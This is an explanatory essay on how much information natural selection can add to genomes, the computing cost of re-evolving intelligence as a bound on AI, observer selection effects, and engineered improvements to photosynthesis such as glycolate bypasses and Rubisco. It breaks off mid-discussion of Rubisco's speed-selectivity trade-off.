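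The long genome works because Alice spreads the message over so many genes that random errors mostly cancel out. She makes each gene slightly more likely to have the variant she wants, instead of trying to fix each one. Error-correcting codes protect data on noisy lines in a similar way, by spreading each piece of a message over many symbols.

### A general limit

MacKay and Watkins had shown that the old limits fail in particular models. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers a broad class of models, with or without sex. They define information by comparison with evolution without selection. Imagine running the history of a population many times from the same starting point, and then running it many times again with selection switched off, so that only mutation and chance are at work. Selection has added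 information to the extent that the two sets of outcomes differ. If ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome u with selection, and φ(u) its probability without, the information in bits is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u) / φ(u)].

For a gene with two variants that are equally likely without selection, D is 1 bit if selection makes the better variant certain and about 0.53 bits if selection makes it 90% likely. If selection fixes n letters of DNA exactly and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits.

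The outcome u can be the state of the whole population, the genome of one randomly chosen member, or that member's traits. The information can't increase from each of these to the next, so a limit for the population is also a limit for genomes and for traits. This answers Worden's complaint that earlier writers had measured the information in DNA without saying how that information related to bodies.

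The limit depends on how unequally selection makes animals reproduce. Hledík and colleagues call this inequality the cost of selection, C = Σ x w log₂ w, where x is the share of the population with a given genome and w is the number of offspring its carriers have relative to the average. When half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit. When only one in eight reproduces, C is 3 bits. Worden and Yudkowsky took these numbers as the limit for a whole species.

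Hledík and colleagues proved that the limit is larger by a factor that depends on population size:

gain in information per generation ≤ k × N × C.

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each offspring. Each of the N offspring needs k parents, so a generation involves kN choices of a parent, and C measures how much selection influences each choice. The old limits included only one of these choices.

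### Strong and weak selection

A population can approach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one animal in a population of 100 has a useful mutation. The mutation would have a 1% probability of taking over by chance alone. It is certain to take over in one generation only if its carrier is the only animal that reproduces. The population then gains log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6 bits, so the gain is 1 bit per unit of C. The formula would allow an asexual species to gain 100 times as much, but here all 100 choices of a parent repeat the same information.

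According to Hledík and colleagues, strong selection is wasteful because most of it goes into making the mutation spread much faster than it would by chance. Once the mutation has taken over, the population is the same as if the spread had taken a thousand generations, so it retains the same amount of information.

Weak selection wastes much less. Chance alone takes on the order of N generations to settle which variant of a gene wins, so a small bias has a long time to act. While selection is weak, its cost and the information gained both grow with the square of the advantage s, and the gain can reach N bits per unit of cost. As s increases, the cost keeps rising but the information levels off, because selection can do no more than make a useful variant certain to win. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, so they found only 1 bit per unit of cost.

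A single gene under weak selection holds very little information, but many together can hold a lot. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 genes, in which the better variant of each gene gave an advantage of 1%. Each child took every gene at random from one of its two parents, with a mutation rate of one in 2,000 per gene. Once the population had stabilized, its genomes held 88 bits of information, and maintaining them required only 0.0012 bits per generation. The 88 bits amount to less than a tenth of a bit per gene, which means that the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time rather than half.

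Under strong selection, the same mutation rate and cost would have maintained less than 2 bits, according to the formula Hledík and colleagues derive for that case. Without sex, the simulated populations held less information at any given cost. Very strong selection also reduced the information they held, because removing most of the parents removed useful variants of other genes.

The formula gives large numbers for populations of realistic size. Suppose N is 10,000, selection acts on both parents, and the variance in relative fitness is 0.1, so an animal's expected number of offspring typically differs from the average by about 30%. When selection is weak, C is the variance divided by 2 ln 2, or about 0.072 bits. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.072, or roughly 1,400 bits per generation, compared with 0.072 bits under the old limit.

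### How slow this leaves evolution

Nobody has measured a species gaining information at close to 1,400 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with 0.03 bits of selection, a population of 10,000 could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, but they consider it unlikely that this happened. Some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and changes in the environment can reverse earlier gains. Much of the selection also goes into maintaining information that the genome already has. A high limit also doesn't help if the useful mutations haven't arisen yet, or if a new organ needs several parts that do nothing by themselves.

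Evolution may well be slow, but counting the deaths that selection requires doesn't prove it for species that reproduce sexually. The argument has to be that useful mutations take a long time to arise, each takes thousands of generations to spread, and selection can't favor a mutation for benefits that come only later. Something close to the older limits on how much information a genome can hold still applies to organisms that never exchange genes.

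At 25 years per generation, the human ceiling of 1,400 bits is about 56 bits a year, which is what computers usually use to store seven typed characters. An insect with a population of a million and 25 generations a year would have a ceiling of about 3.6 million bits a year. Intelligence nevertheless evolved furthest in large animals that breed slowly.

Worden's conclusion about the brain also no longer follows. With a ceiling of 1,400 bits per generation, selection could have added up to about 14 megabytes of new information over 80,000 human generations, rather than 10 kilobytes. The actual amount for the brain could still be small, but the limit on selection doesn't show that it is.

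The same is true of the size of the whole human design. In the discussion of the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky inferred that the brain's basic learning methods must fit into 25 megabytes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked that, if the limit held, either it should be easier than people think for computers to surpass evolution, or 25 megabytes is enough for almost anything. Without the limit, the safe upper bound is the full genome's 750 megabytes. Biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of human DNA, or about 110 megabytes, and according to Hledík and colleagues those stretches probably hold less information than their length allows. But the remaining DNA could hold a good deal more information, spread across many letters that each have a tiny effect.

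### What a designer can learn from a test

Hledík and colleagues extend the limit to animal breeding and to genetic algorithms, programs that make random changes to a design and keep the versions that score best. In a genetic algorithm, N is the number of designs the program tests per round. A superintelligence that worked only this way could use larger populations and shorter generations than nature does, but the same limit would apply.

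Selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves, a number that combines the effects of all its genes with a great deal of luck. Most engineers get more detail from each test. When they test an engine, for example, they can measure the temperature, pressure and vibration of each part. A reading that distinguishes 1,000 levels supplies up to 10 bits, so 1,000 independent readings of one prototype could supply up to 10,000 bits. Matching that would take 10,000 animals, even if each one's survival or death supplied a full bit. Real readings overlap, and many are irrelevant, so the actual gain is smaller. But engineers can also use the readings to help identify which part failed, whereas the gene responsible for a death can't be identified from the death alone.

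A designer can also put information into a design without any test, by calculating what will work or by using what others have already learned. In the story about the flies, Watkins had to forbid Alice from editing DNA directly, because she could then write her message into a fly in a single generation, and the number of flies she could breed would no longer limit the length of the message.

A designer also doesn't need selection to remove copying errors. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a computer built from unreliable parts can work reliably if each part's failure rate is below a threshold. Aaronson used this result to sketch an improved genome with extra letters that would reveal the errors in each generation. The cell would then correct all but one error, chosen at random, so that evolution could continue. Computers already check stored files in a similar way,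 so a program of any length can stay intact through millions of copyings without selection.

These advantages shrink when a designer can judge a design only as a whole. To find out whether a new kind of artificial mind was good at science, an engineer might have to build it, train it and wait for its discoveries. If the result were a single score, with no sign of what caused it, the engineer would get about as little information from each attempt as selection gets from each animal.

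## What it would cost to rerun the evolution of intelligence

Even an engineer who learned only a single score from each attempt could try to repeat what natural selection did. Trial and error led from the first nerve cells to the human brain, so a program that ran enough of the same trials on simulated animals might produce something as intelligent. The amount of computing this took would be a rough upper limit on what human-level AI could need, provided that evolution's success on Earth wasn't a fluke.

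### From flight to intelligence

Moravec argued by analogy with aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the various intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence about machine intelligence. Chalmers put the argument as a short deduction. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long. So people will probably build human-level AI before long.

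Shulman and Bostrom, who quote both, broke the reasoning into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it isn't hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. If it isn't hard for an evolutionary process, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Intelligence is "hard" to evolve, in the sense used here, if a planet with life needs extraordinary luck to produce it. The third premise needs support from outside biology, such as a reason to think AI researchers are good at finding new methods. But anyone confident enough of that doesn't need the argument, because researchers that good might succeed even where blind search would fail.

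Another version of the argument relies on faster hardware instead of cleverness. It assumes that computers will soon be able to repeat evolution's search in a reasonable time, and a calculation can test this assumption.

### The cost of simulating every brain

Shulman and Bostrom first identified the parts of evolution that a programmer could skip. Much of evolution's work went into the molecules that supply cells with energy, which computers don't need because they run on electricity. If what matters for AI is how nervous systems are organized, then a rerun needs to cover only animals with neurons, and only the last billion years. Today those animals include about 10^19 insects, compared with about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells that could be left out.

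Simulating brains would probably take most of the computing, because they have to develop, learn and act before the program can compare how well two animals do. The estimate therefore counts neurons. If every insect has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10^24 in total. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture fewer than 10 million people were alive at once, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

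To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The speed required is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 × the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on the level of detail:

| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
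| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure is right, but their own inputs put the lower one at 10^34. To reach 10^31, the program would have to simulate each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of such progress would not be enough, but it would add 15 orders of magnitude and just reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take another twenty years.

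### What an engineer could leave out

No sensible engineer would copy evolution's search exactly. Evolution selects for many things besides intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It also gets stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could notice when this happens and widen the search for a while, or give the simulated animals progressively harder intelligence tests. A good test might take far less computing than simulating an animal's whole life.

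Shulman and Bostrom thought such changes would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they found no basis for saying whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. A rerun might need savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude to be practical.

Population size is one reason the saving is so uncertain. Some models of asexual species suggest that a population of a million adapts about half as fast as one of a trillion. If so, an engineer could simulate a millionth as many animals for twice as many generations and reduce the computation by nearly six orders of magnitude. But sexual species may benefit more from large populations, in which case the same cut would slow the search much more. The right population size depends on the path to intelligence, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

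Simulating the animals' surroundings could raise the total computation again, because the simulation would have to compute the detailed physical world that evolution already had. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving abstract reasoning would closely resemble nature, and many AI programs already learn in simple games or worlds made of mathematical symbols. They also considered giving the simulated animals robot bodies in the real world, but then evolution would run at its natural speed and major steps could take millions of years.

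### Worms and chemical bonds

Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the world economy. One of its six reference points, the "evolution anchor", is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved.

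She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she allowed 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm. With 10^21 animals alive at a time, that makes 10^25 FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 operations.

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's are speeds that a computer would have to keep up for a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 operations. The low end is close to Cotra's figure because both estimates come to about 10^25 operations per second for all the brains on Earth.

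*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) estimates that all the world's digital processors together performed 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second in 2025. At that rate, 10^41 operations would take 300 billion to 30 trillion years.

Cotra thought engineers could do better than evolution by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of ability, but she kept the figure at 10^41, partly because she might have undercounted. For instance, simulating the effects of the simplest animals' DNA might take more computing than simulating their few neurons. She gave about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computing than the evolution anchor.

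*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) argues that the estimate covers the animals' neurons but not their environment, so it could be too low by many orders of magnitude. The size of the error depends on how detailed the simulated environment must be. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computing as its neurons, the total would only double. If the surroundings took a million FLOP/s per worm, the total would rise a hundredfold, and simulating every molecule in the soil would be infeasible. So 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if fairly simple surroundings are enough.

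Lloyd and Reilly's own count of evolution's operations is far larger, at 10^50 to 10^52, because they count each making or breaking of a chemical bond in a living thing as one operation. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight, and making or breaking a bond takes very roughly 10^-19 joules, so life performs 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second. Over four billion years, that adds up to their total.

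Most of that chemistry keeps cells alive. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that even in a human, signals between neurons make up at most a few percent of the operations. An engineer also would not have to reproduce every bond to reproduce what a brain does, just as a chess program does not have to simulate the wood of the pieces. Lloyd and Reilly's count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence again, though it suggests how much a rerun could take if the chemistry turned out to matter.

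### Why one success proves little

All these totals are based on the assumption that a single rerun would succeed. If only one in a million planets with life produces human-level intelligence, an engineer who copied evolution faithfully might need a million reruns, which would raise a total of 10^41 operations to 10^47.

We can't infer how likely evolution was to produce intelligence from the fact that it did so on Earth, because every intelligent species finds that it evolved, even if the odds were one in 10^1000. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions needed for observers to exist limit what they can observe.

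What a species can infer from its own existence depends on a disputed question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room. You wake up, learn how the experiment works, and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
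- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favors possibilities with more people in them. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then cancels this out, and the odds are even.

The two rules give very different answers about evolution. If you reason as a random pick from all intelligent beings, you can't infer from your existence whether intelligence is common or rare, since every such being lives where evolution produced intelligence. If you instead treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more observers, the odds that intelligence is common rather than rare rise by a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts this second rule should ignore contrary evidence even if it is a trillion trillion to one.

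That result is strange because it makes the study of actual animals almost irrelevant. The same rule implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Some philosophers accept such consequences. For anyone who doesn't, Moravec's argument needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

### Crows, octopuses and locks

An ability that evolved more than once provides such evidence. The selection effect guarantees that our ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other animals evolved it independently.

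The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have memory, use tools and communicate with visual signals. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning, memory and tool use therefore seem fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system.

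Some steps on the route to human intelligence could still have been hard. Crow or octopus brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, just as chess programs beat people at chess without being a step toward general intelligence. Neurons evolved before these lineages separated, perhaps only once, so their evolution could have been lucky. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

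No other species on Earth has reached the human level either, but humans took over the niche and may have prevented another species from reaching it. The first species to reach this level on any planet might do the same, so the lack of a second is weaker evidence than it seems that this level is hard to reach.

Timing also provides evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and, later, Robin Hanson studied the case in which evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compared this to picking five locks in an hour, when you hear only about the people who succeed. Even if one lock takes a million years on average, the people who succeed will have opened it in about a quarter of an hour. The time a step took therefore doesn't reveal how hard it was. But in successful attempts, each hard step and the time left over at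 the end take up roughly equal shares of the hour, which limits how many hard steps there can have been.

The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence arrived 80% of the way through, with 1.1 billion years left. Of all the planets that complete n hard steps while still habitable, a share of 0.8^n would finish that early. The share is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. So intelligence on Earth probably didn't require dozens of hard steps, and under this model it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

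However, a handful of steps could make intelligence extremely rare if each was unlikely enough. Carter thought the timing of its evolution on Earth was evidence for this. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, its late arrival would be odd, and there is no particular reason for the typical time to be close to a planet's lifetime. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer than that.

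The animal evidence is more relevant to AI because an engineer would start with simulated neurons. Even if life and complex cells were unlikely to arise, that wouldn't add to the computation needed. If the unlikely steps came before nervous systems, intelligence could be very rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build. The remaining worry is that real neurons do something important that the simulated ones leave out.

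### Learning from human text

AI developers have already built capable models without rerunning evolution. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a reply there suggests that the largest models used more. These models write software and solve scientific problems, with about a million billionth of the computing in Cotra's evolution anchor. No model yet meets Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, which is matching people in virtually every field.

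Part of the reduction in computing comes from a better search method. Natural selection gets only a single result from each animal's life. Developers instead adjust a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates which way to change each of the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error. Calculating this for all the numbers at once takes only about three times as much computing as running the network.

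But the models also learned from text that people wrote, and evolution had no equivalent. Lloyd and Reilly describe AI as a product of natural intelligence because human language is its foundation. On this view, 10^26 operations counts only the work of copying what evolved minds had already worked out, and the total should include the original work too.

Some of that computation can be estimated. Cotra puts a human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a person performs about 10^24 operations by peak productivity at age 32. Around 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had done that much thinking, the total would be 10^35 operations. Most of that thinking left no written trace. On these figures, all human thought is about a millionth of the evolution anchor.

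This leaves out what those people inherited from evolution. Babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and the structure of language, and with a very efficient way of learning. Training text has to make up for whatever a network lacks at the start. By Cotra's estimate, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, while Lloyd and Reilly put the training data of large language models at 10^14 to 10^15 bits, at least 16,000 times as much.

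They compare those training data with the 10^50 operations in the history of life, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the efficiency and sophistication of living systems. But those operations are chemical events, not stored data. Nearly all of them left nothing behind, and a newborn could inherit only what fits into a cell.

Text can't account for the whole saving, because AI has also done well at things that people don't learn by reading. Cotra's examples include recognizing objects and controlling movement, both of which animals were under strong pressure to do well. She also cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 operations, which animal brains would have performed in less than a second of evolution. She argues that if engineers' methods were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about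 as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were tiny and resembled jellyfish. People did help in these cases, by labeling many of the pictures and providing human games for AlphaStar to imitate at first, but this help was much narrower than the range of human knowledge in text.

The source of the saving hardly matters to Moravec's and Chalmers's conclusion that people could build human-level AI, because people have the text. The success of AI also supports their conclusion better than the history of life can. Intelligent observers will always find that their own evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was, but nothing guarantees that their computers will learn to write software. If workable designs for intelligence were as rare as one in 10^1000, a fairly simple training method should have failed, even with so much text to learn from.

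The saving is weaker evidence that a designer could go far beyond evolution. A model that imitates human writing has no examples to follow beyond the best human work. Developers already supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever scores well. This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and much of programming. Where the only test is a slow experiment, the designer again gets little information from each attempt, and nobody has a good estimate of the resources the search would require.

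## Photosynthesis: improving an evolved process

Photosynthesis, by which plants build sugar from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, is easier to study than intelligence. Researchers can measure its efficiency, calculate a theoretical maximum, and grow a modified plant next to an ordinary one. Improving it is also a hard test for a designer, because selection has had about three billion years to improve the enzyme at its center.

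### Why didn't it evolve already?

Anyone who proposes to improve an organism should be able to explain why natural selection hasn't already made the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might enhance healthy people, but the challenge applies to any evolved trait.

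Many biologists would expect a designer to fail to improve on evolution. Francis Crick credited Leslie Orgel with the maxim "evolution is cleverer than you are". People who say that evolution couldn't have done something, or did it badly, have usually missed something. Bostrom and Sandberg think this is often right. Even ordinary medicine, which only tries to repair the body, frequently fails or does harm. But they describe three kinds of good answer to this objection.

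One reason evolved designs can be improved is that the trade-offs have changed. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. A drug that gave people more mental energy and made them burn more calories might have harmed a hunter-gatherer but suit someone with plenty of food.

People also want something different from what selection favors. They quickly get used to good experiences and start wanting more. This may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it doesn't make anyone happier, so a change that reduced it could be good for people even if it left them with fewer children.

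The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't make the improvement. Evolution can't produce some materials. Adding carbon to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that cells release in the reaction that powers most enzymes, so no animal has diamond teeth. Selection can also get stuck when the steps toward an improvement are harmful. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so selection can't remove it gradually. Other useful changes are still spreading or haven't arisen yet.

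If a change looks purely beneficial and nobody can explain why selection didn't make it, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting an unnoticed harm. A good explanation removes that reason for doubt, but the change may still fail for other reasons. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) add that it will become more reasonable to expect to outdo evolution as technology advances. Work on photosynthesis shows how far human engineers have got.

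### How plants fix carbon

Photosynthesis takes place in chloroplasts, the green compartments of leaf cells. Pigments there absorb light, and the cell stores the energy in small carrier molecules, chiefly ATP. A series of reactions called the Calvin cycle then uses this energy to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. Each turn of the cycle begins when the enzyme Rubisco attaches one molecule of carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar. The product splits into two three-carbon molecules. The plant makes sugar from some of these and uses the rest to rebuild the five-carbon sugar.

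Rubisco is slow. McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, measured about 3.5 reactions per second for the tobacco version. Plants compensate by making so much Rubisco that it makes up 20 to 50% of the soluble protein in their leaves.

Rubisco also sometimes reacts with oxygen by mistake. At equal concentrations, tobacco Rubisco reacts with carbon dioxide about 80 times as readily as with oxygen. But inside a chloroplast, oxygen outnumbers carbon dioxide by roughly 27 to 1, so there are only about three correct reactions for every wrong one. *Synthetic biology in plants* likewise puts the share of reactions that use oxygen at about 25% at 25°C in C3 plants, the large group that includes wheat, rice and soybeans.

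When Rubisco takes oxygen, one product is a two-carbon molecule that the Calvin cycle can't use and that becomes toxic if it builds up. Plants recycle it through a pathway called photorespiration, which turns two of these molecules into one useful three-carbon molecule and releases the fourth carbon as carbon dioxide. For every 100 reactions, Rubisco captures 75 carbon atoms and the plant loses about 12 of them, or a sixth. The recycling also uses energy. Together, these losses reduce the efficiency of C3 crops by 20 to 50%, and most in hot, dry places.

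Rubisco probably has this fault because it appeared when the atmosphere contained no oxygen, so confusing oxygen with carbon dioxide did no harm, as the science writer Matt Ridley explains in *Fixing photosynthesis*. C4 plants, such as maize and sugarcane, have since evolved a way to concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, which uses some energy but prevents most of the mistakes. This arrangement has evolved about 65 times, starting roughly 35 million years ago, but most plants still don't have it.

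According to Ridley, plants often store just 1% of the sunlight that falls on a leaf as biomass, though some kinds store up to 4%. The usual calculation puts the theoretical maximum at about 4.6% for C3 plants and 6% for C4 plants. More than half of the energy in sunlight is lost because chlorophyll can't use infrared light and leaves reflect some of the rest. Plants then lose much of what remains in making sugar. These maximums assume the pigments and reactions that plants now have, so a redesigned plant might exceed them.

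### A shorter pathway in tobacco

If Rubisco can't avoid its mistakes, engineers can try to reduce the resulting losses. The natural recycling pathway runs through three compartments of the cell and releases its carbon dioxide in one that contains no Rubisco. In *Synthetic glycolate metabolism pathways stimulate crop growth and productivity in the field*, South, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019) gave tobacco plants shorter pathways that stay inside the chloroplast. They chose tobacco because it is easy to modify and grows into a dense canopy like that of a food crop.

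The researchers tried three designs. One used five genes from the bacterium *E. coli*, and another combined genes from *E. coli*, pumpkin and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*. The most successful used just two new genes, one from a green alga and one from pumpkin. Its enzymes completely break down the waste molecule, glycolate. This releases more carbon dioxide than the natural pathway, but does so right next to Rubisco, which can recapture it. The researchers also made versions in which they largely silenced the gene for the protein that exports glycolate from the chloroplast, so that more glycolate would take the new route.

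The comparison plants came from the same laboratory procedure but had not inherited the new DNA, so the procedure couldn't explain any difference. Each field plot held 36 plants, and the researchers collected data from the middle 16, which had neighbors on every side, as in a crop. In 2016 they tested all three designs in a single block of plots. The alga-and-pumpkin plants with the silenced exporter produced 20% more dry biomass than the comparison plants. In 2017 the researchers focused on that design and planted five separate blocks, and the gain was 24%. Without the silencing, the gain was 10%, which was too small to rule out chance.

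Two of the lines hardly used their new genes and grew no better than ordinary tobacco in 2016, which is good evidence that the pathway caused the extra growth. The gain in photosynthesis was fairly small. In 2017 the modified plants took in an estimated 5 to 8% more carbon dioxide over a day. But a plant that grows slightly faster has more leaf area the following week, so the advantage compounds.

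The engineers didn't foresee all of this. A computer model had predicted that the *E. coli* design would do best once the exporter was silenced, but silencing it removed the design's benefit, perhaps because the design's enzymes couldn't handle so much glycolate. Calculations also suggest that the winning pathway uses more ATP than the natural one, so its advantage isn't simply lower energy use. South and colleagues found it by building and testing 17 versions of their designs, far fewer than the number of variants exposed to natural selection.

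Tobacco would have had difficulty evolving this pathway. It can't breed with algae, so it couldn't acquire the algal gene. Silencing the exporter also harms a plant that has no alternative pathway, so the new pathway would have had to come first. But the pathway may be better for a farmer who wants leaves without being better for wild tobacco. Selection favors plants that leave more offspring, whereas the researchers harvested leaves and stems after about seven weeks. In a greenhouse test, only one line with the silenced exporter produced significantly more seed by weight.

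In grain crops, the extra growth has to reach the seeds to raise yields. *Climate change challenges, plant science solutions* describes a similar bypass in rice that raised photosynthesis by 22%, but the yield gains in field tests depended on the season. According to *Photosynthetic Responses to Rising CO2 and Temperature*, such pathways seem to help most in hot weather, because Rubisco then more often binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide.

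### New cycles for fixing carbon

More ambitious projects add whole cycles of reactions that no plant has naturally. In September 2025, a team at Taiwan's national research academy announced *Arabidopsis* plants with a second carbon-fixing cycle alongside the natural one (Academia Sinica, 2025). The added cycle, called the McG cycle, makes acetyl-CoA, the two-carbon building block of fats. Plants normally make acetyl-CoA from a three-carbon product of the Calvin cycle and lose the third carbon as carbon dioxide. The McG cycle instead captures an additional carbon, and it can also turn glycolate into acetyl-CoA without losing any carbon.

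*Endowing plants with a dual-cycle heart to boost CO2 fixation* (Zhao, Hao and Chen, 2026) reviews the results. The team added six foreign enzymes to the chloroplasts. The plants took in carbon dioxide at twice the normal rate, weighed three times as much, and produced three times as much seed without taking longer to mature. Stored fat in their leaves rose 200-fold. By leaving out the enzyme that starts processing glycolate, the team found that most of the extra growth depended on recycling glycolate. Academia Sinica gives smaller figures, with a 50% gain in carbon-fixation efficiency and two to three times the biomass. Some of the difference may come from what each source measures.

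Tripled seed production would be an enormous advantage in nature, so the difference between what selection favors and what farmers want can't explain why plants didn't evolve this cycle. The better explanation is that selection couldn't assemble a cycle of six foreign enzymes if most of them do nothing without the others. Or the plants may have a weakness that appears only outdoors, where they would face drought, insects and poor soil. Zhao and colleagues list field performance, energy use and genetic stability among the problems still to solve, and James Liao, who led the work, said it could not immediately solve food security or carbon emissions. Until someone grows these plants in a field, Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge is only partly answered.

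Bacteria are easier to rebuild than plants. In *One-carbon fixation via the synthetic reductive glycine pathway exceeds yield of the Calvin cycle*, Dronsella, Orsi and colleagues (2025) replaced a soil bacterium's Calvin cycle with a pathway that needs less energy. The bacterium lived on carbon dioxide and formate, a one-carbon compound, and its yield rose by 17%. Another design, the CORE cycle, works in living cells but not yet in plants. *Design and implementation of aerobic and ambient CO2-reduction as an entry-point for enhanced carbon fixation* (2025) calculates that it could recycle Rubisco's waste with 27% less ATP than photorespiration, and would take in carbon dioxide instead of releasing it.

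Such a cycle can fail in a plant even when the plant photosynthesizes faster. One team built a short cycle that fixed carbon in a test tube and put its genes into camelina, an oilseed crop. The plants changed shape and photosynthesized faster, but one of the core enzymes was undetectable, so *In vitro demonstration and in planta characterization of a condensed, reverse TCA cycle* (2025) concludes that the cycle probably wasn't running. The extra photosynthesis seems to have come from wider pores in the leaves, which let in more carbon dioxide.

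### Is Rubisco already the best compromise?

All of these projects work around Rubisco. Many biologists long thought that improving the enzyme itself was nearly hopeless, because a faster Rubisco would have to be less accurate. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small, uncharged molecules, so it is hard to build a pocket that admits one and excludes the other. The usual explanation is that the enzyme distinguishes them partway through the reaction, by binding the half-finished carbon dioxide product more tightly. Tighter binding makes the enzyme more selective but also slows the rest of the reaction.

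Natural Rubiscos seemed to fit this explanation. *A Cyanobacterial Screening Platform for Rubisco Mutant Variants* (2025) notes that faster versions are often less selective, in plants and algae as well as in bacteria. Some bacteria that live with little oxygen have very fast, unselective Rubiscos, while plants have slow, selective ones. If chemistry forces this trade-off, each species may already have nearly the best enzyme for its conditions. Decades of disappointing attempts to engineer a better Rubisco also supported this view.

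Later data have weakened the case. *Understanding carboxysomes to enhance carbon fixation in crops* (2025) describes the early correlation between speed and selectivity as loose, and points to evidence that ancestry explains part of it. Closely related plants inherit similar enzymes, so twenty species that got their slow, selective Rubisco from one ancestor are closer to one observation than to twenty. McDonald and colleagues report that the trade-off among plants is weaker than biologists first thought and may largely reflect how slowly Rubisco evolves.

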